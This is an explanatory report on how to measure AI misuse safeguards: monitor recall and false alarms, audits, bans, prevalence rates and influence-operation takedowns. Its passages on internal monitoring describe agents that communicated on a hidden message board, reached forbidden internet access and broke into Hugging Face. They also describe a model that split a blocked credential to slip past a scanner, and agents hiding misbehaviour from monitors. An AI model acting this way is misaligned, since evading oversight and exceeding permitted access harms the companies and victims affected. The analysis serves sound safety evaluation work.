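| Success after a refusal (q) | Companies' judgements about rival tools | Mostly assumed |
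| Number of people who try (N) | Past attacks and expert opinion | Assumed |

In a trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models may seldom have refused, or participants may have asked another model when one did. The trial can't separate these explanations because it had no group using models without safeguards. Participants may also have asked many questions that the safeguards were never meant to block.

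Anthropic's announcement says Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If so, its refusals could prevent a great deal of harm, at least until a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. But the announcement includes no measurement of what such a person could do with other tools.

Anthropic later explained that it had adopted stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift for people with basic scientific training. The precaution was reasonable because a mistake could kill many people, but that doesn't show how much harm the protections prevent.

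Real cases of misuse can help, but they don't show how many people gave up after a refusal. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) tries to judge how much more harm attackers caused with AI than they would have caused without it. That is the right comparison for uplift, but the report covers only people who managed to misuse the company's models.

A trial could measure the missing quantity directly by giving everyone the internet and rival models, then randomly assigning each person either the company's guarded model or an unguarded version. The difference in success between the two groups would be what the refusals prevented, after accounting for substitutes. Researchers would need about 200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in growing cells, or nearly 800 per group if rival models supplied half the help. Computer-based tasks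 would be much cheaper at that scale, and the larger effects that Zhang and colleagues found suggest that fewer people might be enough.

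## How can anyone tell what a monitor misses?

People who test a safeguard with jailbreaks know which of their requests were harmful, so they can count how many got through. Nobody has a complete list of the harmful requests made to a live product. A company that monitors real conversations normally learns only about the ones its monitor flags, and the harmful ones that the monitor misses remain among millions of harmless ones.

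### Why most alarms are false

A monitor either flags a conversation or doesn't, and either decision can be right or wrong, so there are four possible results. Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a month, and 100 of them are harmful. The monitor flags 95% of the harmful conversations (its recall) and 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
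|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives, or misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | About 10,000 (false positives) | About 9,989,900 (true negatives) | 9,999,900 |

Only 95 of about 10,095 flagged conversations are harmful, so the monitor's precision is about 1%. Its overall accuracy is 99.9%, but that figure is not useful here because a monitor that never flagged anything would be accurate 99.999% of the time.

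Precision is low because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to 1. If π is the prevalence of harm, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

If 1% of conversations were harmful, the same monitor would have a precision of 91%. So a company that measures precision on a test set with many harmful examples will get a far higher figure than its reviewers will see in practice.

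A precision of 1% can still be useful. Harm is over 900 times as common among flagged conversations as among all conversations, and people can feasibly read 10,000 conversations but not 10 million. But small increases in the false-alarm rate soon produce more flagged conversations than people can read.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, had several models, including GPT-6 Astra, read AI agent logs that METR's reviewers had already labelled by hand. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating to get a better score on a task) and about 80% of the sandbagging (hiding an ability). Across 10 million harmless sessions, that rate would produce 500,000 false alarms.

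Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors aren't yet suitable for catching nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. That is true if the misbehaviour is fairly common. If an auditor flags a share F of all sessions, the estimated prevalence is

π = (F − f) / (r − f).

If a monitor flags 80% of harmful sessions (r), 5% of harmless ones (f) and 12.5% of sessions overall, the estimated share of harmful sessions is 10%. If f were really 6%, the estimate would fall only to about 9%. But if one session in 100,000 were harmful, an error of 0.1 percentage points in f would change the estimate by more than 100 times the true share.

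### What a clean audit can prove

Reviewers can learn a monitor's precision by reading every conversation it flags, but they can't learn its recall this way, because finding 95 harmful conversations doesn't tell them whether there were 100 in total or 3,000.

Suppose they also read 10,000 unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and find no harm. If a share p of the unflagged conversations were harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of n would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

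(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If p were higher than 3/n, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound.

For 10,000 conversations, the bound is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the monitor could have missed up to about 3,000 of the nearly 10 million unflagged conversations. It caught 95, so its recall could be as low as 95 in 3,095, or 3%.

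The monitor's true recall in this example is 95%, and the audit is very unlikely to find any misses because there are only five. But the audit would also find none about 91% of the time if the monitor had missed 95 conversations and its recall were only 50%. To rule out a recall below 50%, reviewers would need to check about 315,000 conversations and find no misses. At three minutes each, that would take nearly 16,000 hours.

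Even this assumes that reviewers recognise harm when they read it. If they overlook half the harmful conversations, the possible number of misses doubles.

### Better ways to look for misses

Several methods need less reading than a random audit, but each depends on an assumption that may be false.

| Method | How it estimates recall | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Planted test cases | Counts how many known harmful cases the monitor flags | Real harmful cases are about as easy to detect as the planted ones |
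| Random audit | Finds the share of unflagged conversations that are harmful | Reviewers recognise harm, and the sample is very large |
| Weighted sampling | Audits suspicious conversations more heavily, then corrects for doing so | The suspicion scores are informative |
| Two independent detectors | Counts how many of one detector's finds the other also made | The detectors don't share blind spots |
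| Reports from victims or police | Checks whether the monitor had flagged cases that came to light elsewhere | Reported cases resemble unreported ones, and someone can link them to conversations |

The easiest way to estimate what a monitor misses is to plant known attacks and count how many it catches. If it catches 190 of 200, its recall on attacks like those is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 98%. Its recall on real attacks could be much lower, because some may use methods the testers didn't think of. If half of real attacks do, and the monitor catches 10% of those and 95% of the rest, its overall recall is about 53%.

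Cases based on past incidents are more realistic than invented ones, but a company can only replay incidents that somebody noticed. The collection therefore leaves out the kinds of misuse that the company's monitors are worst at finding.

Weighted sampling makes better use of reviewers' time. Suppose four of the monitor's five misses are among the 10,000 unflagged conversations with the highest suspicion scores. Reviewers who read those 10,000 would find all four but learn nothing about the other 9.98 million. They could instead read half the suspicious group, count each harmful conversation twice, and then read a random sample of 5,000 of the rest. They would find about two misses in the suspicious group and correctly estimate four. If they found none in the random sample, the upper bound on misses outside the suspicious group would be about 6,000, twice as high as before, because the random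 sample is half the size.

Weighted sampling helps find misses to learn from, but it is a poor way to prove that there are few others. OpenAI describes a method of this general kind, called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose the most valuable data for safety evaluation.

An evaluator with two detectors can estimate the total number of harmful conversations from the overlap in what they find. Suppose detector A finds 80 harmful conversations and detector B finds 50, including 40 that A also found. A caught 40 of B's 50, so its estimated recall is 80%, and the estimated total is 80/0.8, or 100. If another 40 harmful conversations were in a language that neither detector handles, the true total would be 140 and A's recall would be 57%. Two language models trained on similar text may well share such blind spots, so a second classifier isn't independent just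 because it comes from another company.

A detector is better at finding what a monitor misses if it relies on different evidence. OpenAI has used reasoning models to look for subtle signs in users' reactions that a model has failed them, even when the users haven't realised it. This can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to define. It would work less well for deliberate misuse, since a fraudster has no reason to react badly when the model writes a convincing phishing email.

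Victims and police provide evidence that depends even less on the company. If police trace 20 frauds to a chatbot and its monitor had flagged eight of them, the estimated recall is 40%, though with so few cases the 95% interval runs from 19% to 64%. Police may also find careless criminals more easily than careful ones. A monitor probably does too, in which case the 40% estimate would be too high.

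For misbehaviour by the AI itself, a developer can estimate how many cases to expect and compare that with how many its monitor finds. Ordinary testing rarely turns up a behaviour that occurs once in a million attempts, so Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, use a less safe version of the same model, in which the behaviour is common. They blend the two versions' scores for each possible next word and use the blends to predict the rate in the safer version. On the small model Qwen 3 4B, this took a thirtieth of the usual number of samples. If the method predicted 50 cases in a month's use and the monitor had found 10, the monitor's recall would be about 20%. The test prompts would have to resemble that month's real use, though, and the method would need checking on much larger models.

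Using several methods helps because disagreements between them are informative. If a monitor caught 95% of planted cases but only 40% of cases from the police, that would suggest the planted cases are too easy.

### From a flag to a prevented harm

A flag prevents harm only if somebody, or some program, acts on it in time. Let t be the share of flagged harmful cases in which the company acts before the harm happens. If s is again the share of people who find equally good help elsewhere, the relative reduction in harm becomes

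R = r × t × (1 − s).

Reviewers who spend three minutes on each of 10,095 flags need about 505 hours a month, which is full-time work for three people. If they reach 60% of the harmful cases in time, the monitor prevents 57% of the harm (0.95 × 0.6), setting aside substitutes.

The company could make the monitor more sensitive, so that recall rises to 99% and the false-alarm rate to 0.5%. Reviewers would then have five times as many flags to read. If the longer queue meant they reached only 40% of the flagged harmful cases in time, the monitor would prevent about 40% of the harm (0.99 × 0.4), which is less than before despite the higher recall. The company could solve this by adding reviewers or using a program that puts the most urgent flags first.

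Automatic action is faster, but mistakes affect users directly. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers use interventions proportionate to the concern. For example, a company might pause a suspicious session immediately but have a person review it before closing the account.

OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline:

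- **Late May:** an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, but the leaders handling it didn't know about the message board or understand how significant the communication between agents was.
- **11 July:** agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.
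- **19 July:** an OpenAI security alert flagged suspicious activity, and staff began stopping the tests.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected that activity to Hugging Face.

The alert on 19 July was correct, but it came eight days too late to prevent the break-in and three days after the victim had announced it. It may have prevented further damage. The observation in May came early enough, about six weeks before the break-in, but it didn't lead to action that stopped the agents. An evaluation that counted only whether OpenAI had ever detected the behaviour would record both as successes.

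A company should measure the time from the harmful act to the alert, and from the alert to an effective response. An average response time isn't enough. If a company deals with nine flags in ten within a minute and the rest after a week, the slow tenth may include the most serious cases, because those are often the hardest to judge. The company can also use planted cases to time the whole process without waiting for a real attack, provided reviewers don't know which cases are planted.

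Investigating an alert can also take a great deal of effort. Hall and Thompson report that METR's investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI help to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board after the Hugging Face incident. They also found that the model doing much of the reading often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. An AI reviewer that does this could dismiss a correct alert, and the case would be missed.

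### Measuring deterrence

Monitoring may also prevent harm by discouraging people from trying, though a company has no record of those who never open an account.

To measure how much monitoring deters misuse, an evaluator needs to change what people believe about the monitoring and leave the monitoring itself alone. For example, a company could show a prominent warning to half its new users, chosen at random, and compare harmful attempts in the two groups. Switching the monitor off for a random group wouldn't work, because those users wouldn't know it was off and monitoring would still deter them.

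The company couldn't measure deterrence just by comparing flags between the two groups, because people who see the warning may disguise their requests. Suppose each group makes 200 harmful attempts. In the group without the warning, the monitor catches 90% of them, or 180. In the group with the warning, half the attempts are disguised. The monitor catches 90 of the 100 undisguised attempts and only 40 of the 100 disguised ones, for a total of 130. Flags are 28% lower even though the warning has deterred nobody. To distinguish deterrence from disguise, the company would have to estimate the monitor's recall separately for each group or compare an outcome that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as fraud reports that banks can link to accounts.

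The comparison would still cover only people who had opened an account. To include people who might never open one, a company could announce the monitoring in some regions before others, though news spreads across borders. The evaluation should also allow for people who switch to another chatbot and for legitimate users the warning deters.

If a developer trains an AI agent to avoid whatever the monitor flags, the agent may learn to hide misbehaviour instead of stopping it, and the fall in flags would look like progress. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it modified a classifier used during training to avoid giving models a reason to evade it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) discusses the same problem.

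### What companies publish about monitoring their own agents

Developers now run monitors on the AI agents their own staff use, as well as on customers. Their accounts of this monitoring involve three quantities that are easy to confuse. Coverage is the share of activity that the monitor examines, test recall is the share of known bad cases that it flags, and harm prevented also depends on whether a response comes in time. If a monitor covers 90% of sessions, flags 95% of the bad cases in them and triggers a response in time for half of those, it stops about 43% of the bad cases, but the company could truthfully use any of the three percentages as its headline figure.

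OpenAI has published the most about how its monitors work. In July 2026 it described pausing staff access to a model that could work alone for long periods, because the model kept getting around restrictions. When a scanner blocked an access credential, for instance, the model split it into two disguised pieces and later rejoined them. A monitor that looks at one action at a time could easily miss this, so OpenAI built one that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The new monitor can pause the session and ask the user to check it.

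OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a test in which staff replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The report doesn't give the number of cases or the recall, so readers can't tell whether the safeguards caught 60% or 99% of the misbehaviour.

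The severity ratings also leave room for disagreement. In one low-severity case, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on the machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI may have been right that little was at stake there, but a rating based on what the model attempted could have been higher than one based on what happened.

Replays are also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model doesn't always do the same thing twice. If it would repeat its misbehaviour in only six of ten replays even without the new safeguards, then seeing no misbehaviour in four of ten is no evidence that the safeguards work. Running each situation many times, with and without the safeguards, would separate their effect from chance.

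OpenAI also says it has seen no serious circumvention since it restored access several weeks earlier. That is encouraging, but it relies partly on the monitor whose recall is in question. OpenAI's researchers also used hindsight to improve the recall of the monitor they used to investigate the Hugging Face incident. That was sensible, but a high score on the same incident would then be weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect a new kind of attack.

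By October, OpenAI's system had four automated layers. Probes read the model's internal activity, a second model reviewed what it did, an agent investigated further, and an automated investigation followed before people responded. Layering saves money, but it limits recall if each layer receives only what the previous one passes on. Four layers that each pass on 95% of the harmful cases they receive would pass on 81% overall.

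OpenAI lists three ways of evaluating its monitoring system: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. The combination is good because audits can find problems nobody thought to simulate. METR's outside testing found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

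Anthropic's risk reports list informal monitoring by staff, automatic monitoring of its coding agent, checks on proposed code changes, security monitoring and ways for outside users to report problems. After its own incidents in 2026, the company extended its "offline" monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents. Offline monitoring examines records after the event, so it can improve the next response but usually can't stop the action it detects. The extension increases coverage but doesn't necessarily change recall or the share of harm the company prevents.

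Anthropic failed to notice a gap in its classifiers' coverage for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report in which the company disclosed the gap. This appears to be the gap that left 133 million contractor conversations without filters for biological weapons. The lack of alarms didn't reveal the problem, because a classifier raises no alarms when it isn't running or when nobody is misbehaving.

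Planted cases would have quickly distinguished a classifier that was off from one that had nothing to flag. If Anthropic had sent one harmful test request a day through every channel, a working classifier with 95% recall would have missed three in a row only once in 8,000 times. Three days without a flag would have been reason enough to check whether the classifier was on.

Anthropic also had Claude review a section of the report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web says that Claude found the section candid and largely faithful, but thought one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticism. Claude pointed out that it had a conflict of interest because the report is about Claude models, which makes its criticisms more persuasive than its praise.

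To measure the harm that agent monitoring prevents, a developer could run the same risky tasks many times in a sealed test environment. The monitor could pause the agent in a randomly chosen half of the runs and only record what it would have done in the other half. The difference in completed damage would be the monitor's effect on those tasks. The recording-only runs would also show how often the agent stops by itself and how many minutes usually pass between the first suspicious action and the damage, which is how quickly a response must come to prevent it.

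## Do usage policies and account bans reduce misuse?

When monitoring detects that someone is misusing a chatbot, the company often closes the account. The usage policy gives the company grounds to do this. The policy is also supposed to prevent some misuse from happening, because some people who know a rule will obey it. Each step between writing the rule and reducing misuse needs its own measurement.

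| Step | What to measure | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Users learn the rule | Share of users who know whether a given use breaks it | Surveys |
| The rule deters some of them | Fall in attempts among users who saw the rule | Warnings shown to a random half of users |
| The company detects violations | Recall | Planted cases and audits |
| The company closes accounts | Share of detected violators it bans, and share of bans that are mistakes | A second review of randomly chosen cases |
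| Banned users stay away | Share who return, or who do the same thing with another tool | Payment details, police and bank records |

Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a chatbot if it had no rules. If 200 of them learn the rules and 50 of those give up, 950 go ahead. If the company's monitor catches 60% of the 950, the company bans 570 people, and if half of them come back, 285 stay away. The rules and bans together have stopped 335 people from misusing this chatbot, though some of them will use a different one. The company would report 570 bans, or more if it also banned the people who came back.

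A usage policy by itself probably matters most to people with something to lose. A bank's lawyers will read the policy before the bank builds a product on a chatbot, but someone already committing fraud has little reason to care about it. Russian propagandists got around OpenAI's ban on access from Russia by using VPNs, which hide a user's location (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

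### Eleven million bans

Anthropic publishes totals for bans, appeals and reversals every six months. The figures below come from *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and that page's January and July 2026 editions.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
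| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold in the latest period. Misuse may have grown that much, perhaps only because Claude had more users. Anthropic doesn't report the total number of accounts alongside the bans, so readers can't calculate the ban rate.

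The total may also have come to include more kinds of ban. In August 2025, Anthropic described the bans as a response to violations of its usage policy, while later editions also mention its terms of service and its list of supported countries. The new wording doesn't prove that the count changed, but it does mean the total mixes very different cases. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* confirms that the company may ban an account created in an unsupported location. A student who created one there to get help with homework would count the same as someone writing malware. A breakdown by reason would separate these cases.

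Better detection is another possibility, and breaking reports down by detection method helps to test it, as in Anthropic's child safety figures. The company reported 613 pieces of content to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2025, when the only detection method it described was matching against known images. It has since added a classifier that finds uncatalogued images. In the first half of 2026 it made 15,079 reports, of which 2,018 came from the classifier and 12,614 from matching. Matching alone therefore produced about 20 times as many reports as a year earlier, though Anthropic may have changed the unit from pieces of content to reports. The classifier accounts for only a small part of the rise. More users, more scanning or a longer list of known images could account for the rest.

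Returning users can inflate the number of bans even when nothing else changes. If each banned person returns with probability q, and the company always catches them again, the average number of bans per banned person is 1/(1 − q). That is 2 bans if half of them return after each ban and 10 if 90% do, so the total would rise fivefold because bans had become worse at keeping people out.

Faster detection has a similar effect. Take a spammer who always returns and needs one day to set up a new account. If the company takes 30 days to catch each account, it bans the spammer about six times in six months, and the spammer is active 97% of the time. If it takes three days, it bans the spammer about 45 times, and the spammer is still active 75% of the time. Bans have risen nearly eightfold, much as Anthropic's did, but the spammer's active time has fallen by less than a quarter. The improvement is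 real but far smaller than the rise in bans. To tell these explanations apart, a company would have to estimate how many different people it had banned and how long each account was active before the ban.

The appeals figures are just as hard to interpret. The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or heard from different kinds of people. Only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal. There were about 42,000 wrongful bans if all of them were overturned on appeal, and about 1.2 million if mistakes were as common among people who didn't appeal. The true number is probably in between, because people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal.

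Meta publishes a measure closer to what is needed: precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about one action in 11 or 12 was a mistake. Anthropic could publish the same figure for its bans by having a second team review a random sample of them.

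### Counting what people see

Social media companies used to face the same criticism that AI companies face now, and some responded by publishing the prevalence of content that breaks their rules. YouTube's version is the violative view rate, which Google's *Transparency Report* defines as the estimated proportion of video views, excluding spam, that go to videos violating YouTube's rules. A forbidden video adds to the rate in proportion to its views, so one that YouTube removes before anyone watches it adds nothing.

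YouTube estimates the share of views that go to violating videos by sampling thousands of views a day and sending the videos to human reviewers. Violations are rare, so it uses weighted sampling to make the estimate precise, as *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) explains. A classifier sorts videos into four levels of risk, with a fifth group for videos with no score yet, and reviewers check a larger share of the riskier groups.

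In Barnett's illustration, the safest group has 80% of views and a violation rate of 0.05%, while the riskiest has 1% of views and a violation rate of 5%. The riskiest group therefore adds slightly more to the overall rate (0.01 × 5% = 0.05 percentage points) than the safest does (0.8 × 0.05% = 0.04 percentage points). With the other three groups included, the overall rate is 0.2%. Sampling 4,000 views a day with this method gives a standard error of 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,800 views to do as well.

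In early 2021, YouTube's violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, was 0.18%, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. YouTube also removed 9.6 million individual videos that quarter, but that number could have risen or fallen without changing how often people watched forbidden videos. The violative view rate had stayed between 0.17% and 0.20% for five quarters, so exposure was roughly steady.

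Meta's figures on fake accounts show even more clearly why a count of bans isn't enough. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) records that Facebook acted on 1.7 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2021, yet fake accounts still made up an estimated 5% of its monthly active users. Meta also said it found 99.9% of the accounts it acted on before any user reported them. It treats this "proactive rate" as an indicator of how well it detects violations, but the rate leaves out the fake accounts Meta missed. A company that finds 99 fake accounts itself, learns of one from a user and misses 900 has a proactive rate of 99%, even though it caught only 10% of the fake accounts.

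### What the auditors checked

Google paid Barnett, a statistician at MIT, to review YouTube's method, which he called "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound". He had no access to the underlying data and did not evaluate the quality of decisions made by YouTube's reviewers. The accounting firm EY examined Meta's figures for late 2021 and concluded that they were fairly stated, but it gave no opinion on whether Meta had labelled content correctly.

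Those labels matter more than the arithmetic. If YouTube's reviewers missed a third of the violations in the sample, the true rate would have been 0.27% instead of 0.18%, an error nine times the published margin. An auditor could check for this by asking independent reviewers to label some of the same videos without seeing the original decisions.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest platforms. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the audit reports of 19 platforms and search engines and found significant discrepancies in how they carried out their transparency duties. The audits mainly test compliance, and the overall verdict can be crude. Google (2025) objects that it met 94% of its audited obligations but still got a "negative" opinion for each service, because one failure is enough for a negative opinion. An AI company's auditor could avoid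 that problem by reporting an error rate for each published figure.

No AI company appears to publish an equivalent of the violative view rate for its chatbot, although Google and Meta both make chatbots and know how to calculate one. The closest figure is OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, but it measures distress rather than misuse and depends on what OpenAI's systems detect.

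A chatbot version would measure the share of conversations in which the model gave forbidden help. Reviewers would have to read private conversations, which needs stronger safeguards than watching public videos. Like any random audit, the method should be practical for spam and everyday fraud but would reveal almost nothing about very rare misuse, such as building a weapon.

### When the rule or the ruler changes

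Prevalence lets an evaluator compare misuse before and after a policy change, provided the definition of misuse stays the same. YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, and the violative view rate rose slightly, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. People may have been watching the same videos as before. To tell whether the stricter rule worked, YouTube would have to apply the new definition to views from both periods.

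Changes in how companies review content can be as misleading as changes in their rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025 because Meta had improved its reviewers' training and procedures.

Even with a stable measure, outside events can outweigh the effect of a policy. Violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% of views to 0.15–0.16% in late 2025, which Meta attributed to changes in its detection technology. By the second quarter of 2026 it had risen to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributed to world events. Both explanations may be right, and the new technology may still have been preventing many views of such content. But anyone judging it by a simple before-and-after comparison would have concluded in December that it worked, then reversed that conclusion in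 June.

Meta's strongest evidence is the fall in the prevalence of nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, after it used language models to close gaps in enforcement. Prevalence was steady in most other categories, so a general change in Facebook's audience is an unlikely explanation. However, Meta had said in March that it was also starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this, so some of the fall of almost 30% could come from the new measurement method. Meta could rule this out by having its old reviewers label a sample from both periods.

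An abrupt restriction on an AI product is easier to study than a gradual improvement. In January 2026, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, got new limits on editing images of real people. A good study of that change would take a random sample of publicly posted edits from each day before and after it. Reviewers who didn't know the dates would label the edits using one definition of misuse. Edits of cartoons or landscapes, which the limits didn't cover, could serve as a control for changes in Grok's popularity. The study would still miss people who moved to private chats or other apps, and a scandal can by itself reduce or increase demand for the restricted images. A count of blocked requests would have the same problems and would show only that the limits were active.

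### Two influence campaigns

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two covert propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Its report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, is more useful than a list of closed accounts because it also assesses the campaigns' reach. OpenAI used the IO Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far a campaign spreads into public discussion.

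The Russian operators ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, whose staff in Latin America apparently didn't know whom they were working for. In one case the operators claimed to have posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a controversial nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI rated the operation 5, the highest it had given any operation it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

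The Iranian operators wrote under seven false names and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI gave the articles a rating of 4. It gave the operators' social media comments only a 2, because few people viewed, liked or answered them.

The comments had attracted little attention while the operators still had their accounts, so their low reach can't be credited to the ban. Comments from unknown accounts usually get little attention. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that campaigns that got stories into established outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

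Both ratings describe what happened before the accounts closed, and a ban can affect only what happens afterwards. So the high rating for the Russian campaign doesn't show that the ban failed, either.

How the operators used ChatGPT gives a rough idea of what they lost. The Russians mostly used it to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with it, so losing the account may have been little more than an inconvenience. The Iranians used it to polish long articles in English. Darren Linvill, who studies propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that it had helped the articles sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. A ban could hurt the Iranians much more, unless another model writes equally good English.

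An evaluator could count new articles under the Iranian bylines. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about six or seven appeared each month. A fall to zero would be encouraging, but editors who had read the news would also turn the writers away, and the operators could invent new names. OpenAI closed the accounts and publicised the campaign, so any fall would be the combined effect of both. To separate the effects, OpenAI could ban some campaigns a few weeks before exposing them and measure what changes in between.

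A ban makes its own effects harder to measure because it cuts off a source of information. OpenAI learned about the Russian campaign partly from reports the operators wrote in ChatGPT. The reports were unreliable because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, but they gave investigators claims to check. After the ban, the operators will presumably write their reports elsewhere, where OpenAI can't see them.

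### Where banned users go

Some banned users go back to the same company. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation it called "Stop News" in October 2024, and a year later it was banning the operation's accounts again, according to *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). By then the operators were also trying to make videos with other companies' tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that the company increasingly finds hostile groups using several models.

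A user banned from one chatbot loses little if they already use another. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence network, had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude.

A Chinese case comes closer to showing that people switch to other models when one refuses to help. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the campaign apparently went ahead without OpenAI's model, and that the wider effort used Chinese models that the operators ran themselves. The refusal may still have made the campaign slower or less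 effective.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported similar behaviour among hackers on 24 November 2026. They were using cheap open models and illicitly resold access to commercial ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nobody can ban people from using an open model on their own computers. A customer banned from a commercial model can buy resold access and keep using the same model through an account in someone else's name.

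The agency's finding shows that attackers use substitutes, so s, the share of blocked people who find equally good help elsewhere, is above zero. It doesn't show how large s is. Hackers who gave up after a ban carried out no attacks for the agency to notice, and some of those it did notice may never have been banned and may have chosen an open model because it was cheap.

Substitutes also differ in quality. Suppose a company bans 100 hackers, each with a 10% chance of a successful attack using its model, a 6% chance using an open model and a 2% chance without AI. Without the ban, there would be 10 successful attacks on average. If 40 of the hackers buy resold access to the company's model, 30 switch to an open model and 30 stop using AI, there would be 6.4. The ban would prevent 3.6 attacks, or 36%, even though 70 of the hackers still use AI. Shutting down the resellers would prevent another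 3.2 attacks if all their customers stopped using AI, but only 1.6 if they all switched to open models.

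## How can a safeguard be judged against a disaster that has never happened?

Hackers attack often enough for an evaluator to count their successes with and without a ban. Nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack with an AI model's help, so an evaluator has no outcomes to count when judging the safeguards against one. A year without a known attack therefore doesn't show that they work.

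### What quiet years prove

Suppose that without a safeguard, disasters would strike at random about once every ten years, a rate of 0.1 a year. Divide a period of t years into n short intervals. The chance of getting through one interval without a disaster is 1 − (rate × t)/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is that number multiplied by itself n times. As the intervals get shorter, the result approaches

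exp(−rate × t).

If disasters occur at a rate of 0.1 a year with a useless safeguard, the chance of three years without one is exp(−0.1 × 3), or 74%. If the safeguard halves that rate, the chance is exp(−0.05 × 3), or 86%. Three years without a disaster are therefore only about 1.16 times as likely if the safeguard works. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that it works at 54%.

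After t years without a disaster, the evidence favours the better safeguard by exp(−0.05t)/exp(−0.1t), or exp(0.05t). This ratio reaches 20 to 1 when t is ln(20)/0.05, or about 60 years. But even a safeguard that does halve the rate has only a 5% chance of producing 60 years without a disaster, because three disasters would be expected in that time.

A disaster would also be only weak evidence that the safeguard is useless. The chance of at least one in three years is 26% with the useless safeguard and 14% with the better one, so a disaster is less than twice as likely with the useless one.

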